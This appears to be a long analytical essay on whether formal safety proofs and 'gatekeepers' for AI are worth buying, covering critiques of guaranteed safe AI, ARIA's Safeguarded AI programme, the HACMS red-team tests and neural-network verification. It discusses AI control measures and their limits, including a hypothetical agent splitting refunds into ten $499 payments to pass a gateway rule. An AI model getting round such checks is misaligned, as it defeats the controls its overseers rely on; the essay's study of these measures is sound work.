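| How critical the software is decides whether verification is useful | 22 | H |
| Verification needs a lot of expertise | 19 | C |
| Communicating with non-experts is hard | 15 | b |
| Proofs are hard to maintain when code changes | 12 | C |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 | k |
| The balance of costs and benefits holds back adoption | 10 | all of them |

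These are counts of people who raised a point in conversation, so the 19 who did not mention costs and benefits may still think verification is too expensive. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since 17 of the 30 helped to develop the tools they use. Their doubts are more believable because they would gain if verification became popular. But Brugger and colleagues recruited people for their experience of verification, so the study doesn't show what firms that never tried it were thinking.

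Verification seems especially hard to justify for AI products, for two reasons. Developers retrain and replace models often, and a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next. The requirements for an open-ended assistant are also much vaguer than those for an encryption library. A rule in a gateway avoids both problems, because it can be specified precisely and can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

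Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 researchers and practitioners for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*. Respondents generally considered formal methods useful but hard to use, and intended to use them more than they had in the past. Gleirscher and Marmsoler write in their introduction that strong evidence for the methods' effectiveness is scarce and largely anecdotal. A buyer who wants a figure for k would therefore struggle to find one, and may reasonably spend the money on something with a better record.

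### What a seller cannot see

All of this evidence omits what a proof is worth to the people the client's product might hurt. A seller learns what it is worth to the client, and nobody on a sales call represents those people. Suppose a £1m proof would save the client £0.4m and save strangers £2m. The client declines, and Dodds correctly concludes that the project would not have broken even for the client, but society misses out on a net gain of £1.4m. This is consistent with Dodds's claim that engineers are mostly rational within the bounds of their own systems and problems, which is about private costs and benefits.

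Herley's calculation does not have this weakness because he added up the losses of the whole population. Nobody on the sellers' side has added up the losses from failures that a proof would prevent. Without that total, the sellers' experience is good evidence that buyers are not being foolish, but only weak evidence that society would gain nothing from the proofs buyers decline.

### Proofs that money cannot buy

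Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, a companion article, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. If aliens threatened to destroy humanity unless it verified GCC, a large and widely used compiler, within a year, governments could hire enough mathematicians to do it, so the job is merely expensive. The critics of guaranteed safe AI believe that many of the proofs it needs are difficult, and that a buyer who pays for them will not get guaranteed safety.

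Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that he estimates has about a million users. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about its weights. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact makes the problem easier, but in his view it also makes the conclusions irrelevant.

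Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees about weights, but replies that the programme doesn't need proofs about them because it checks what the AI proposes to do against a world model. This reply succeeds, and the refund gateway already works without any theory of the language model behind it. But the approach demands much more of the world model when the property concerns anything outside the computer.

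Hatfield-Dodds next objects that reality is partly unknown. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, so in his view the programme has only moved the problem. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann answers, gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain design errors, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson adds that a proof about physical events would need detailed data on the initial conditions, which nobody could collect for a human body or a city.

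### Cautious models and short horizons

Ammann answers both critics with sound over-approximation. The model has to include everything that can really happen, and it may include other things. If nothing in the model is dangerous, nothing that can really happen is either.

In an invented example, an AI system controls the charging of a large battery that must never get hotter than 50°C. Sensors show that the battery starts between 20°C and 24°C, and the model assumes that charging heats it by at most 2°C a minute. After t minutes the temperature is at most 24 + 2t, so the battery is safe for 13 minutes whatever the AI does. The engineers do not need the exact starting temperature or a full account of the chemistry. Ammann's reply therefore fully answers Dickson's point about initial conditions for this kind of system.

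After 14 minutes, however, the cautious bound is 52°C and the proof fails, even if the battery has only reached 30°C. Bounds widen as the model predicts further ahead, which is why Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann accepts that guarantees may cover only short periods and proposes combining them with a simple backup controller.

In the example, the battery warms by at most another 4°C after the backup cuts the current. Once a minute, a checker takes a new reading and lets the AI continue only if the temperature is certainly no higher than 44°C. Another minute of charging could add 2°C and the warming after the cutoff another 4°C, so the battery still cannot pass 50°C. The AI could run for years this way, even though each check covers only the next few minutes.

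This reply also works for batteries, since engineers know how to build all the parts. It works less well when there is no safe state to return to. For example, a backup controller can't retrieve a leaked password or make someone forget a lie. Ammann herself excludes chatbots.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, and he described the whole programme as vaporware. Another commenter thought this unfair because the programme was less than a year old and had funded projects under way. One of Ammann's own examples gives Hatfield-Dodds some support. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. The simulation was good enough to produce a robot that could beat some human players but, as Ammann says, there was no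 certified limit on its errors. It therefore lacked the soundness that a safety proof needs.

Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can show that the model is wrong, for example when the battery warms by 3°C in a minute. His better complaint is that advocates discuss simple, well-understood systems when asked whether the method is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it matters. A buyer should ask both questions about the same product.

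### Written assumptions and the right machine

Critics also doubt that anyone can write down what "safe" means. Ammann replies that a specification, like the model, can be cautious. It can rule out certain states, such as a battery above 50°C, without describing everything people value. She points out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where outsiders can inspect them. It is much harder to know how a written list of principles affects the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it.

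This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that proofs rely on unusually shaky assumptions, but a weaker one to a buyer who worries about omissions from the specification. A reader of the refund gateway's specification could notice that it permits ten payments of $499 only if they thought to ask about repeated payments.

Dickson raises the more practical difficulty of knowing whether the machine a buyer receives is the one described in the proof. The manufacturer may have made a mistake or left a backdoor. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods, supported by special hardware, that tie a proof to a particular system. For ordinary software, a digital signature can already tie a proof to a particular file. For physical machines, Ammann's proposal depends on tamper-resistant hardware that she says could be developed, and she agrees that the buyer would have to trust it.

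Another proposal is to have AI write verified software tools and use those instead of a general AI system. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of building such tools but objects to relying on them as a substitute. He expects machine learning to stay ahead at the tasks it does best, so people would keep using it. He also thinks someone could easily turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

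Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, replied in the comments on Ammann's post that nobody has to give up machine learning, as long as the AI system submits a proof with each solution for a simple gatekeeper to check. That works for tasks whose goals people can state formally. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work these tasks make up, and the programme's value to buyers depends heavily on the answer. Omohundro also concedes that models small enough to run on a phone may become dangerous. Their owners could leave out the gatekeeper, so he wants to protect the infrastructure that such models might attack.

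### The DNA synthesis machine

The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order, which a terrorist might use to produce a virus. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark for proposing that these machines prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson says that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body, molecule by molecule.

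Ammann thinks an over-approximation would be enough. A virus has to get into human cells, so a checker could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in, simulating only a tiny patch of cell membrane each time. If no pair could let it in, the virus could not infect anyone. Because the test over-approximates, it would also block some useful gene therapies, so she would add a store of antibodies against the suspicious proteins and refuse only the sequences that no antibody could counter.

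She says this is too hard for current technology, so the reply depends on tools that do not exist. It also covers only one danger, so a sequence that codes for a poison or a wheat disease could pass the test and still do enormous harm.

Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. He denies that he and Tegmark wanted the machine to work out which sequences are safe. The proof would require no biology, only comparing a sequence with a list, which is easy. Protecting the machine from physical tampering is harder, and some of the technology for that does not exist yet.

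The list answers the charge that the proof is impossible, but the proof may still add little. Omohundro says that today's machines let anybody make anything, so a list could remove a lot of risk. But ordinary, well-tested software could enforce the same list. The proof would matter if a very capable attacker, perhaps an AI system, could find a bug that the tests had missed. The list would also burden laboratories, since much of their work uses new sequences that the board would first have to approve.

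### Low past use as evidence

Few people have bought formal proofs, which may suggest that the proofs aren't worth having. Omohundro accepts that low past use is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expects AI to make proofs more worthwhile by producing much stronger attackers and by making proofs much easier to produce. He also blames the profession, which he thinks has preferred sloppy engineering ever since Alan Turing first proved facts about programs in 1949. He says a 1979 paper by three computer scientists set the field back by decades.

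The history is not very convincing. Some of Dodds's prospective clients had read about formal methods and were excited about them, but most still found better uses for their money. Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely unsafe. Even if he is right, a system with a proof may still be unsafe, since the proof may concern the wrong property.

His point about cost is much stronger, and the AI-assisted proof of Signal's protocol supports it. Dickson argues that such progress helps mainly with proving, while the harder work is in the models and specifications. That still seems true of proofs about bodies and cities. But for proofs about software, the price Dodds's clients refused to pay is a poor guide to what buyers should do now.

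The earlier proof cost £1m and was worth only £0.5m to society. If AI cuts the cost to £0.2m, the same proof would bring society a net gain of £0.3m. A buyer who bears a fifth of the harm would still decline, because their share of the benefit is only £0.1m. Their refusal was justified at the old cost, but at the new cost it is a market failure.

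## Intermediate views: proofs for some components, and products that do not yet exist

Buyers may be right to decline a proof even if they bear too little of the harm from failures. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, takes this view of ordinary software. He writes that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. He thinks low use may be partly due to bugs being an externality, whose cost falls on users rather than developers. But he adds that verification would be very hard and expensive even for a developer who bore that cost.

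Kleppmann's evidence is the work it took to prove the operating-system kernel seL4 correct. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann gives no figure for the harm that bugs do, so his claim about most systems is a judgement. He also notes that engineers rarely use formal methods even for medical devices and aircraft. Bugs in those can kill, so proofs might be worth the work there.

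Kleppmann thinks that, in the inequality, s is below 1 and k·H is below C. Refusing a proof is then rational rejection, and a law that made developers pay for all the harm would not change it. The externality starts to matter when proofs get cheaper. In the earlier example, the buyer declined a proof at £0.2m because it would save them only £0.1m, although it was worth £0.5m to society. If the price fell below £0.1m, the buyer would pay for the proof unprompted. The market failure therefore lasts only while the price is between the buyer's saving and the proof's value to society, and the smaller the buyer's share of the harm, the further the price has to fall to end it.

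Kleppmann expects language models to make formal verification much cheaper. He suspects that the last obstacle will be cultural, because people will take time to realise that formal methods have become practical. A buyer who still assumes the old price might refuse a proof that would save them money. He also expects that if an AI system proves that the code it writes is correct, nobody will have to review that code by hand. This saving has little to do with harm to strangers and goes entirely to the developer, so it could justify a purchase even when s is tiny.

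### Grids but not chatbots

Kleppmann generalises about most systems, whereas Nora Ammann sorts them by type. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rules out chatbots and recommends electrical grids, supply chains and critical software. She says scientists should understand the domain well, and chaotic behaviour, in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones, should not dominate it. The problem should also not depend on what one individual does, unless individual differences average out. For example, a grid operator can predict the demand of a million households fairly well without knowing when any one of them will switch on its kettle, whereas a chatbot deals with one person at a time.

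In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, David Dalrymple (2024) adds commercial conditions for a good early application. It should already have a controller to compare the new one with, and it should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year at full scale. Unreliability should also be what keeps AI out of it. He does not think reliability is key in entertainment, media, advertising or sales.

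If this view is right, each explanation can be true of a different component. A hospital might sensibly want a proof about the software that controls a drug pump, but none about the chatbot that answers patients' questions. If few hospitals bought either proof, that could be a market failure for the pump software and a justified rejection for the chatbot, and a single sales figure for verified AI would not distinguish the two.

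How much this matters depends on how much work falls on the provable side. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work that was, but nobody gave a figure. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together have a wide reach, because the same workflow could produce all of them.

A problem may also suit verification but have no finished product yet. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, published in May 2026, accepts that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes certificates instead. The standard example is a number, calculated from the state of the system, that keeps falling until the system settles where it should, as a marble loses energy while rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If a checker confirms that the number always falls, the system must settle. Writing such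 a formula by hand is hopeless for very complicated systems, so an AI system would learn one and a small, trusted program would check it. No one has yet done this for a real grid, so operators have no product to buy.

### Nothing to buy

No buyer is known to have been offered a general-purpose model, such as a large chatbot, with a safety proof about its weights. Low uptake is therefore not evidence of how much harm buyers bear or how well they judge a proof. If there is a failure, it happens earlier, when companies and governments decide which research to fund.

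Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that very little research was going into quantitative safety guarantees, because people commonly considered them impossible or impracticable. Those people may have been right, so the absence of a product could reflect either a market failure or a justified refusal to fund the research. Suppose that £50m of research has a 5% chance of leading to a product worth £2bn to society. The expected benefit is £100m, so the research is worth funding. A private investor who could capture a tenth of the benefit would expect only £10m and refuse, which would be a market failure. But if the chance of success is 1%, the expected benefit is £20m and nobody should fund the research.

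### ARIA's gatekeepers

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this research with £59m through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann later succeeded him. ARIA's programmes are meant for work that is unlikely to succeed without the agency.

The 2024 plan for putting guaranteed safe AI into practice was to build a "gatekeeper" for a particular job, such as balancing a power grid. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification. Another model would search for a proof that the controller's risk of causing harm stayed below a set limit, while training adjusted the controller to make it easier to verify. The operator would deploy the controller only after a verified checker had accepted the proof.

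Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each meant to answer a claim made by sceptics. The first was developing the modelling language and proof checker, to answer the claim that nobody could specify safety in the real world. The second was the machine learning, to answer the claim that provable systems could not compete economically. The third was finding applications, to answer the claim that "no one would really use them". Work in this third area was to end with an organisation running a gatekept system in production, so the original programme included a direct test of demand.

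Dalrymple also hoped that rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees until they had made the world safe enough to remove the restriction. He modelled this as a two-player game. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with unrestricted AI and avoiding an accident, and 0 means an accident. He assumed that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident and gatekept AI a 0.6% chance. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

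| | Rival uses gatekeepers | Rival uses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player uses unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by using gatekeepers if it expects its rival to use them, and by not using them if it expects the rival to go without, because a player who used them alone would probably lose the race. It is therefore stable for both players to use gatekeepers or for neither to, and which outcome occurs depends largely on whether they can reach an agreement and believe in it.

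The nearest thing to an answer to the commenter's question is the model's assumption that gatekept AI would earn 16.9% of what unrestricted AI could earn during a ten-year restriction. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple aimed for more than 5%. Neither figure comes from measuring how much work gatekeepers could do, and the 16.9% hardly affects the result. At his discount rate of 5.33% a year, about 59% of the total value arrives after the restriction ends. Even if gatekept AI earned nothing for ten years, a player would get about 0.59 by keeping to the agreement and 0.50 by breaking it. The agreement is attractive mainly because of the assumed 50% chance of an accident.

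### The programme changes course

By April 2025 ARIA had chosen nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA would fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

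ARIA never awarded the £18m. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed would "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team would add much less. When he told colleagues they would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop, and they then stopped.

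The agency cancelled the area and moved its £18m to the tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a second call for applications in physical systems such as grids, but let existing projects finish. The May 2026 thesis puts cybersecurity first and leaves energy, transport and supply chains until the tools have matured. ARIA has since chosen eight security projects, which share £22m, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

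Ammann gives two reasons for the change in the new thesis. AI has progressed faster than the programme's founders expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She therefore wants to make society more resilient to attacks, and thinks better computer security is urgently needed because AI is making attackers more capable.

### What ARIA learned about demand

Neither reason is about customers. ARIA did not try to sell a finished gatekeeper, and it dropped the planned route to a test, so the change is not evidence of whether buyers would want one. Hatfield-Dodds had written that he would love to see a demonstration project, and perhaps lose his bet against the approach, but he is still waiting for one that controls a physical system.

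The first reason does bear on research funding. If AI companies were going to develop the necessary skills anyway, a public grant would have paid for something the market was already supplying. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools, which firms have less reason to fund because their rivals can use them too. This division of labour is sensible if the tools turn out to be useful. But a model that is good at finding proofs is not a gatekeeper, and somebody still has to write the world model and the specification.

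Faster progress may also have made gatekeepers less valuable. ARIA says it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service, at a time when developers might still have kept high-risk models off the open market. It now considers that hope disproved. If an attacker can get a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, putting a gatekeeper on another model does little to stop the attack, so k is lower for that kind of harm. This does not apply to a grid operator worried about blackouts caused by its own controller, since the availability of other models does not make that controller safer.

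The second reason concerns demand from governments. In Dalrymple's game, a player who adopts gatekeepers alone gets 0.08 instead of 0.28, so a government that expects no agreement should not want them, even though an agreement would make both sides better off. A failure to agree would then be a coordination problem and not a sign that gatekeepers are worthless. This conclusion depends on Dalrymple's assumptions about accidents, and a government that thinks unrestricted AI is fairly safe would not share them.

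There is a little evidence from possible customers. HASH, a start-up with ARIA funding, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team identified promising uses and is working with industrial partners to build and test them. This suggests that companies are interested, but a public grant supported the work, and the companies may not be willing to pay for it themselves.

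The new security projects could produce better evidence, because verified software already exists. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann recalls that an American military research programme built helicopter flight-control software that expert attackers could not break into. She admits that formal methods have still not become an industry standard and names cost as a key problem. ARIA required applicants for its funding to explain how the people who need their software would come to adopt it, so the agency was not assuming that a good proof would be enough to secure adoption.

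If those people adopt it, and later pay for it without a grant, that will support the view that proofs are worth buying for some components. It will be much weaker evidence about general-purpose AI. One commenter on Ammann's earlier post welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that the two are inseparable, because a thief who steals a powerful model can use it for anything. A verified firewall might help keep the thief out, but it would not make the model's answers safer for its users.

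## How much harm the provable properties would prevent

Verified software may keep thieves out, but whether it is worth its price depends mainly on its coverage k, the share of expected harm that the proof removes once cheaper safeguards are in place. Coverage is the product of two factors. The reach of a property is the share of the remaining harm that comes from violations of it. The reliability of a proof is the share of those violations that it prevents in practice. So

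k = reach × reliability.

If violations of a property cause 30% of the harm and the proof prevents 90% of them, the coverage k is 0.27. If violations cause only 2% of the harm, k is 0.02 even with a perfect proof. Ordinary software provides good evidence about reliability (the share of violations a proof prevents) and a little about reach (the share of harm those violations cause).

### Aircraft that attackers could not take over

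The helicopter software that Ammann recalled came from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. HACMS aimed to produce vehicle software without the kinds of bugs that hackers exploit. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. DARPA staff helped write this account, so it is not independent, but the programme did let professional attackers, known as a red team, try to break in.

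The red team had six weeks for each attempt and could read all the source code and design documents. Physical access was out of scope, so the team could attack only remotely. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues explain that it concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

At the start, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight. The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that this software is memory safe, that it discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the aircraft will eventually reach the motor controller. The proof doesn't cover messages that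 never arrive, so jamming could still cut the operator off. The red team attacked the new version for six weeks and could not break in.

Real vehicles mix new software with old, so for the next, harder test the researchers added an unverified camera program running on Linux. The verified kernel seL4 isolated it from the flight software. The red team had full administrator control of the Linux part and destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The helicopter also withstood the attacks, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In a later demonstration, a verified geofence (software that keeps an aircraft inside a set area) kept the helicopter in its zone even after a disloyal mechanic or an infected camera had introduced malware.

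These results suggest that the proofs were very reliable, at least against one team for six weeks at a time. The results are a poor measure of coverage, because the original quadcopter had no security. Requiring credentials would have stopped some of the early attacks without any proof. A fair comparison would need a version of the aircraft with the same new design and careful testing but no proofs.

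The harm a proof would prevent is also hard to estimate when attackers can adapt. Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers found four ways to take over a car remotely. Two relied on memory errors, one in the Bluetooth system and one in the CD player. The third relied on an infected computer at a repair shop, and the fourth on a weak authentication protocol. A proof of memory safety would have closed half of these routes, but it might have prevented much less than half of the harm, since an attacker blocked from one route can try another.

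The helicopter's designers dealt with this through its architecture, verifying only the parts of the software on which the safety of the rest depended. The seL4 kernel is small, yet it protected the flight software from anything the red team ran in the Linux part. A proof about a small component can therefore help protect a much larger system if every dangerous action has to pass through that component.

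### Bugs around the edges

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to find bugs that the proofs had missed. All three are distributed systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement these protocols.

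The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols themselves.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before safely writing the new copy |
| Specifications | 2 | A server altered so that it could carry out a request twice still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | After an internal crash, a tool reported that incorrect programs had passed |

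Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. One of the nine was in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function's logic was correct, but it could run out of memory, which the proof did not cover. The bugs in specifications and tools did no immediate damage, but they could have let a faulty program pass verification.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that the verified parts did so well because a verified component can violate a proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and the specification or verifier has a matching mistake. They also built testing tools that, with fairly little effort, automatically found 13 of the 16 bugs the proofs had missed. This supports Dodds's view that proofs cannot replace tests.

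The same study allows a rough estimate of how many bugs the provable properties would prevent. The researchers examined 555 bugs, excluding minor ones, reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems. Only 12 were in the protocols, compared with 230 in the software that stores data on each machine and 160 in management tools. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the number of bugs in the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and the researchers searched them differently. But the mix of bugs within the unverified systems is still informative. These were mature, widely used products, so their developers' ordinary tests had probably missed most of the bugs.

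Protocol bugs were about 2% of the total. If each did ten times as much harm as any other bug, they would account for 18% of the harm. If engineers also verified the storage software, the proofs would apply to 242 of the 555 bugs, or 44%, but would take much more work. The share of harm that proofs could address therefore depends heavily on how much software the buyer is willing to have verified, and a count of bugs is only a crude guide to that share.

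Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. John Regehr and his colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random programs and checks whether they produce the same results when compiled with different compilers. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in the verified compiler CompCert. Fisher and colleagues trace CompCert's bugs to its front end, which nobody had verified, and to its model of the hardware, which, for example, omitted a limit on the size of a number in one machine instruction.

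CompCert's developers then fixed the front end and verified it too. Csmith kept testing the compiler, for about six years of processor time in total, but could no longer make it generate wrong code. It also never found errors in CompCert's middle stages of translation, though it had found such errors in every other compiler it tested.

In ordinary software, a good proof is highly reliable for the property it states, and the remaining faults are mostly in specifications, assumptions and the unverified code around the verified part. Buyers are probably too pessimistic if they doubt that a proof will work, but they may well be right to doubt that it covers enough.

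### What a proof about a neural network covers

Local robustness, the property that researchers most often try to prove about image classifiers, has a simple formal statement. Suppose a network gives picture x a score for each label, and the label c gets the highest score. The network is robust at x, within a distance ε, if

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′)

for every other label j and every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε. Here f_c(x′) is the score that the network gives label c for the altered picture.

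A typical ε is 1/255, which is one step on the brightness scale that computers use to store pictures. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 3,072 possible pictures. The proof covers all of them, including the vast majority that nobody could ever test.

The property still leaves out most of what can go wrong. It applies to one picture at a time, so proofs for 10,000 test pictures do not cover the next photograph the camera takes. It also does not require the label to be right, so a network that labels a lorry as a bridge is robust if it does so for every x′. The property usually does not cover turning the picture or casting a shadow over it, because these change many pixels by far more than ε.

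Researchers are trying to cover more realistic changes. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, that allows the camera to move, but their example is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

In 2025 the competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it grew to 11 teams and 30 sets. The largest network, an image classifier, appears in 18 problems, which range from altering a single pixel to altering the whole picture. The tools do not necessarily solve these problems. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are especially difficult to verify. One set of problems uses two image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, and its designers had to reduce the number of layers to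 make verification manageable. The two networks label only about 60% of pictures correctly.

Another set of results comes from networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results for three such networks. The last column counts the pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can also prove local robustness.

| Test pictures | ε | Correct | Correct and provably robust |
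|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the network trained for the larger ε is 26 percentage points less accurate. If wrong labels are dangerous, a buyer who chose this network could suffer more harm overall, even though the proof is valid. Verification is also slow. Across six networks, the tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

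Some of the competition's other properties are closer to real accidents. The aircraft collision networks have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and their specifications cover whole ranges of flight situations instead of one picture. Another set of properties concerns whether a network that plans how a power grid operates could break limits on voltage or power flow. Proving such properties could prevent much of the harm, because a collision adviser does harm mainly by giving bad advice.

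The competition also includes small versions of the certificates that Ammann proposes for power grids. In one set, the tools must show that a certificate holds for every state within fixed limits, in systems whose state is described by only two to six numbers. In another, they must prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. To make this easier, the designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. A proof would apply to that network, and somebody would still have to show how closely it matches a real drone.

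The closest example to a chatbot is a pair of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and the other for medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers. The tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer whenever those numbers stay within ranges that cover several rewordings of the sentence. A new rewording could fall outside those ranges, and the proof does not cover the chatbot's reply. Such a classifier could still be a useful filter, but it would address only a small part of what a chatbot can get wrong.

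Verification tools are improving quickly. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. Such progress should let researchers verify larger networks with fewer resources. But even a proof of local robustness for a large chatbot would not show that its advice was true or safe to follow.

### An argument that nobody can verify general AI

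Some critics think the obstacle is mathematical, so better tools will never remove it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of general AI infallibly (never giving a wrong answer), completely (recognising every safe system) and tractably (finishing in a reasonable time).

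The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever send a patient's records to a stranger could also tell whether any program eventually finishes. For any program A, we could write a program B that runs A, sealed off so that A cannot send anything, and sends the records to a stranger if A finishes. Checking whether B ever sends the records would therefore show whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

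Gumbau Mezquita assumes that general AI is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Real computers have limited memory, so a verifier could in principle check every state of one fixed machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this in the preprint, but points out that the search could take impossibly long. Chess is also finite, yet nobody can examine every game. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether it holds on all finite machines.

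The preprint then considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will keep a safety property that the current one has. Adding a second general AI as supervisor does not help, because the same limits apply to verifying the supervisor.

None of this prevents anyone from proving the limited properties in a buyer's contract. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but a buyer needs a proof for only one product. Engineers can design that product so that the proof is possible, as CompCert's developers did. The hardness result for fixed machines describes only the worst case, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges, and useful properties may be much easier to prove.

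A verifier can also be incomplete, rejecting systems it cannot prove safe, much as the cautious battery model ruled out charging after 13 minutes. This reduces performance somewhat.

The HACMS test shows another way to avoid the theorem's limit. The red team could run any program in the Linux part, and no algorithm can predict what every such program will do. The proof about the kernel didn't depend on predicting them, because the kernel kept all of those programs away from the flight software. The refund gateway works the same way.

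The preprint fairly describes such containment as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. But its theorem does not establish its further conclusion that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Even if an AI agent rewrote itself every night and behaved differently each day, a gateway that it could not alter would still block every refund of $500 or more.

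The impossibility results are therefore a good reason to distrust a vendor who claims to have a general method for proving any AI system safe. But they don't help estimate k, because they don't measure how much harm comes from violations of properties that engineers can prove.

### Auditing incidents

Researchers could directly estimate how much harm the provable properties would prevent by taking a random sample of recorded AI incidents and checking whether a property that engineers can prove today would have prevented each one. The sample should be random because famous cases may be unusual. Fonseca and colleagues did a similar study of software, sorting 555 bugs by the component that had failed.

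For each incident, a rater would write down the exact property and name a tool that could have proved it for that system. The rater would then check whether the harm could still have happened by another route, and whether a test, an access limit or another simple safeguard would have stopped it. If either is true, the incident would not count towards k.

Hindsight bias is a serious problem, because a rule against paying out $499 ten times is easy to write after an agent has done it. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving verification experts only the older half of the incidents and asking them to write specifications for similar products. The raters would then count how many of the newer incidents those specifications would have prevented.

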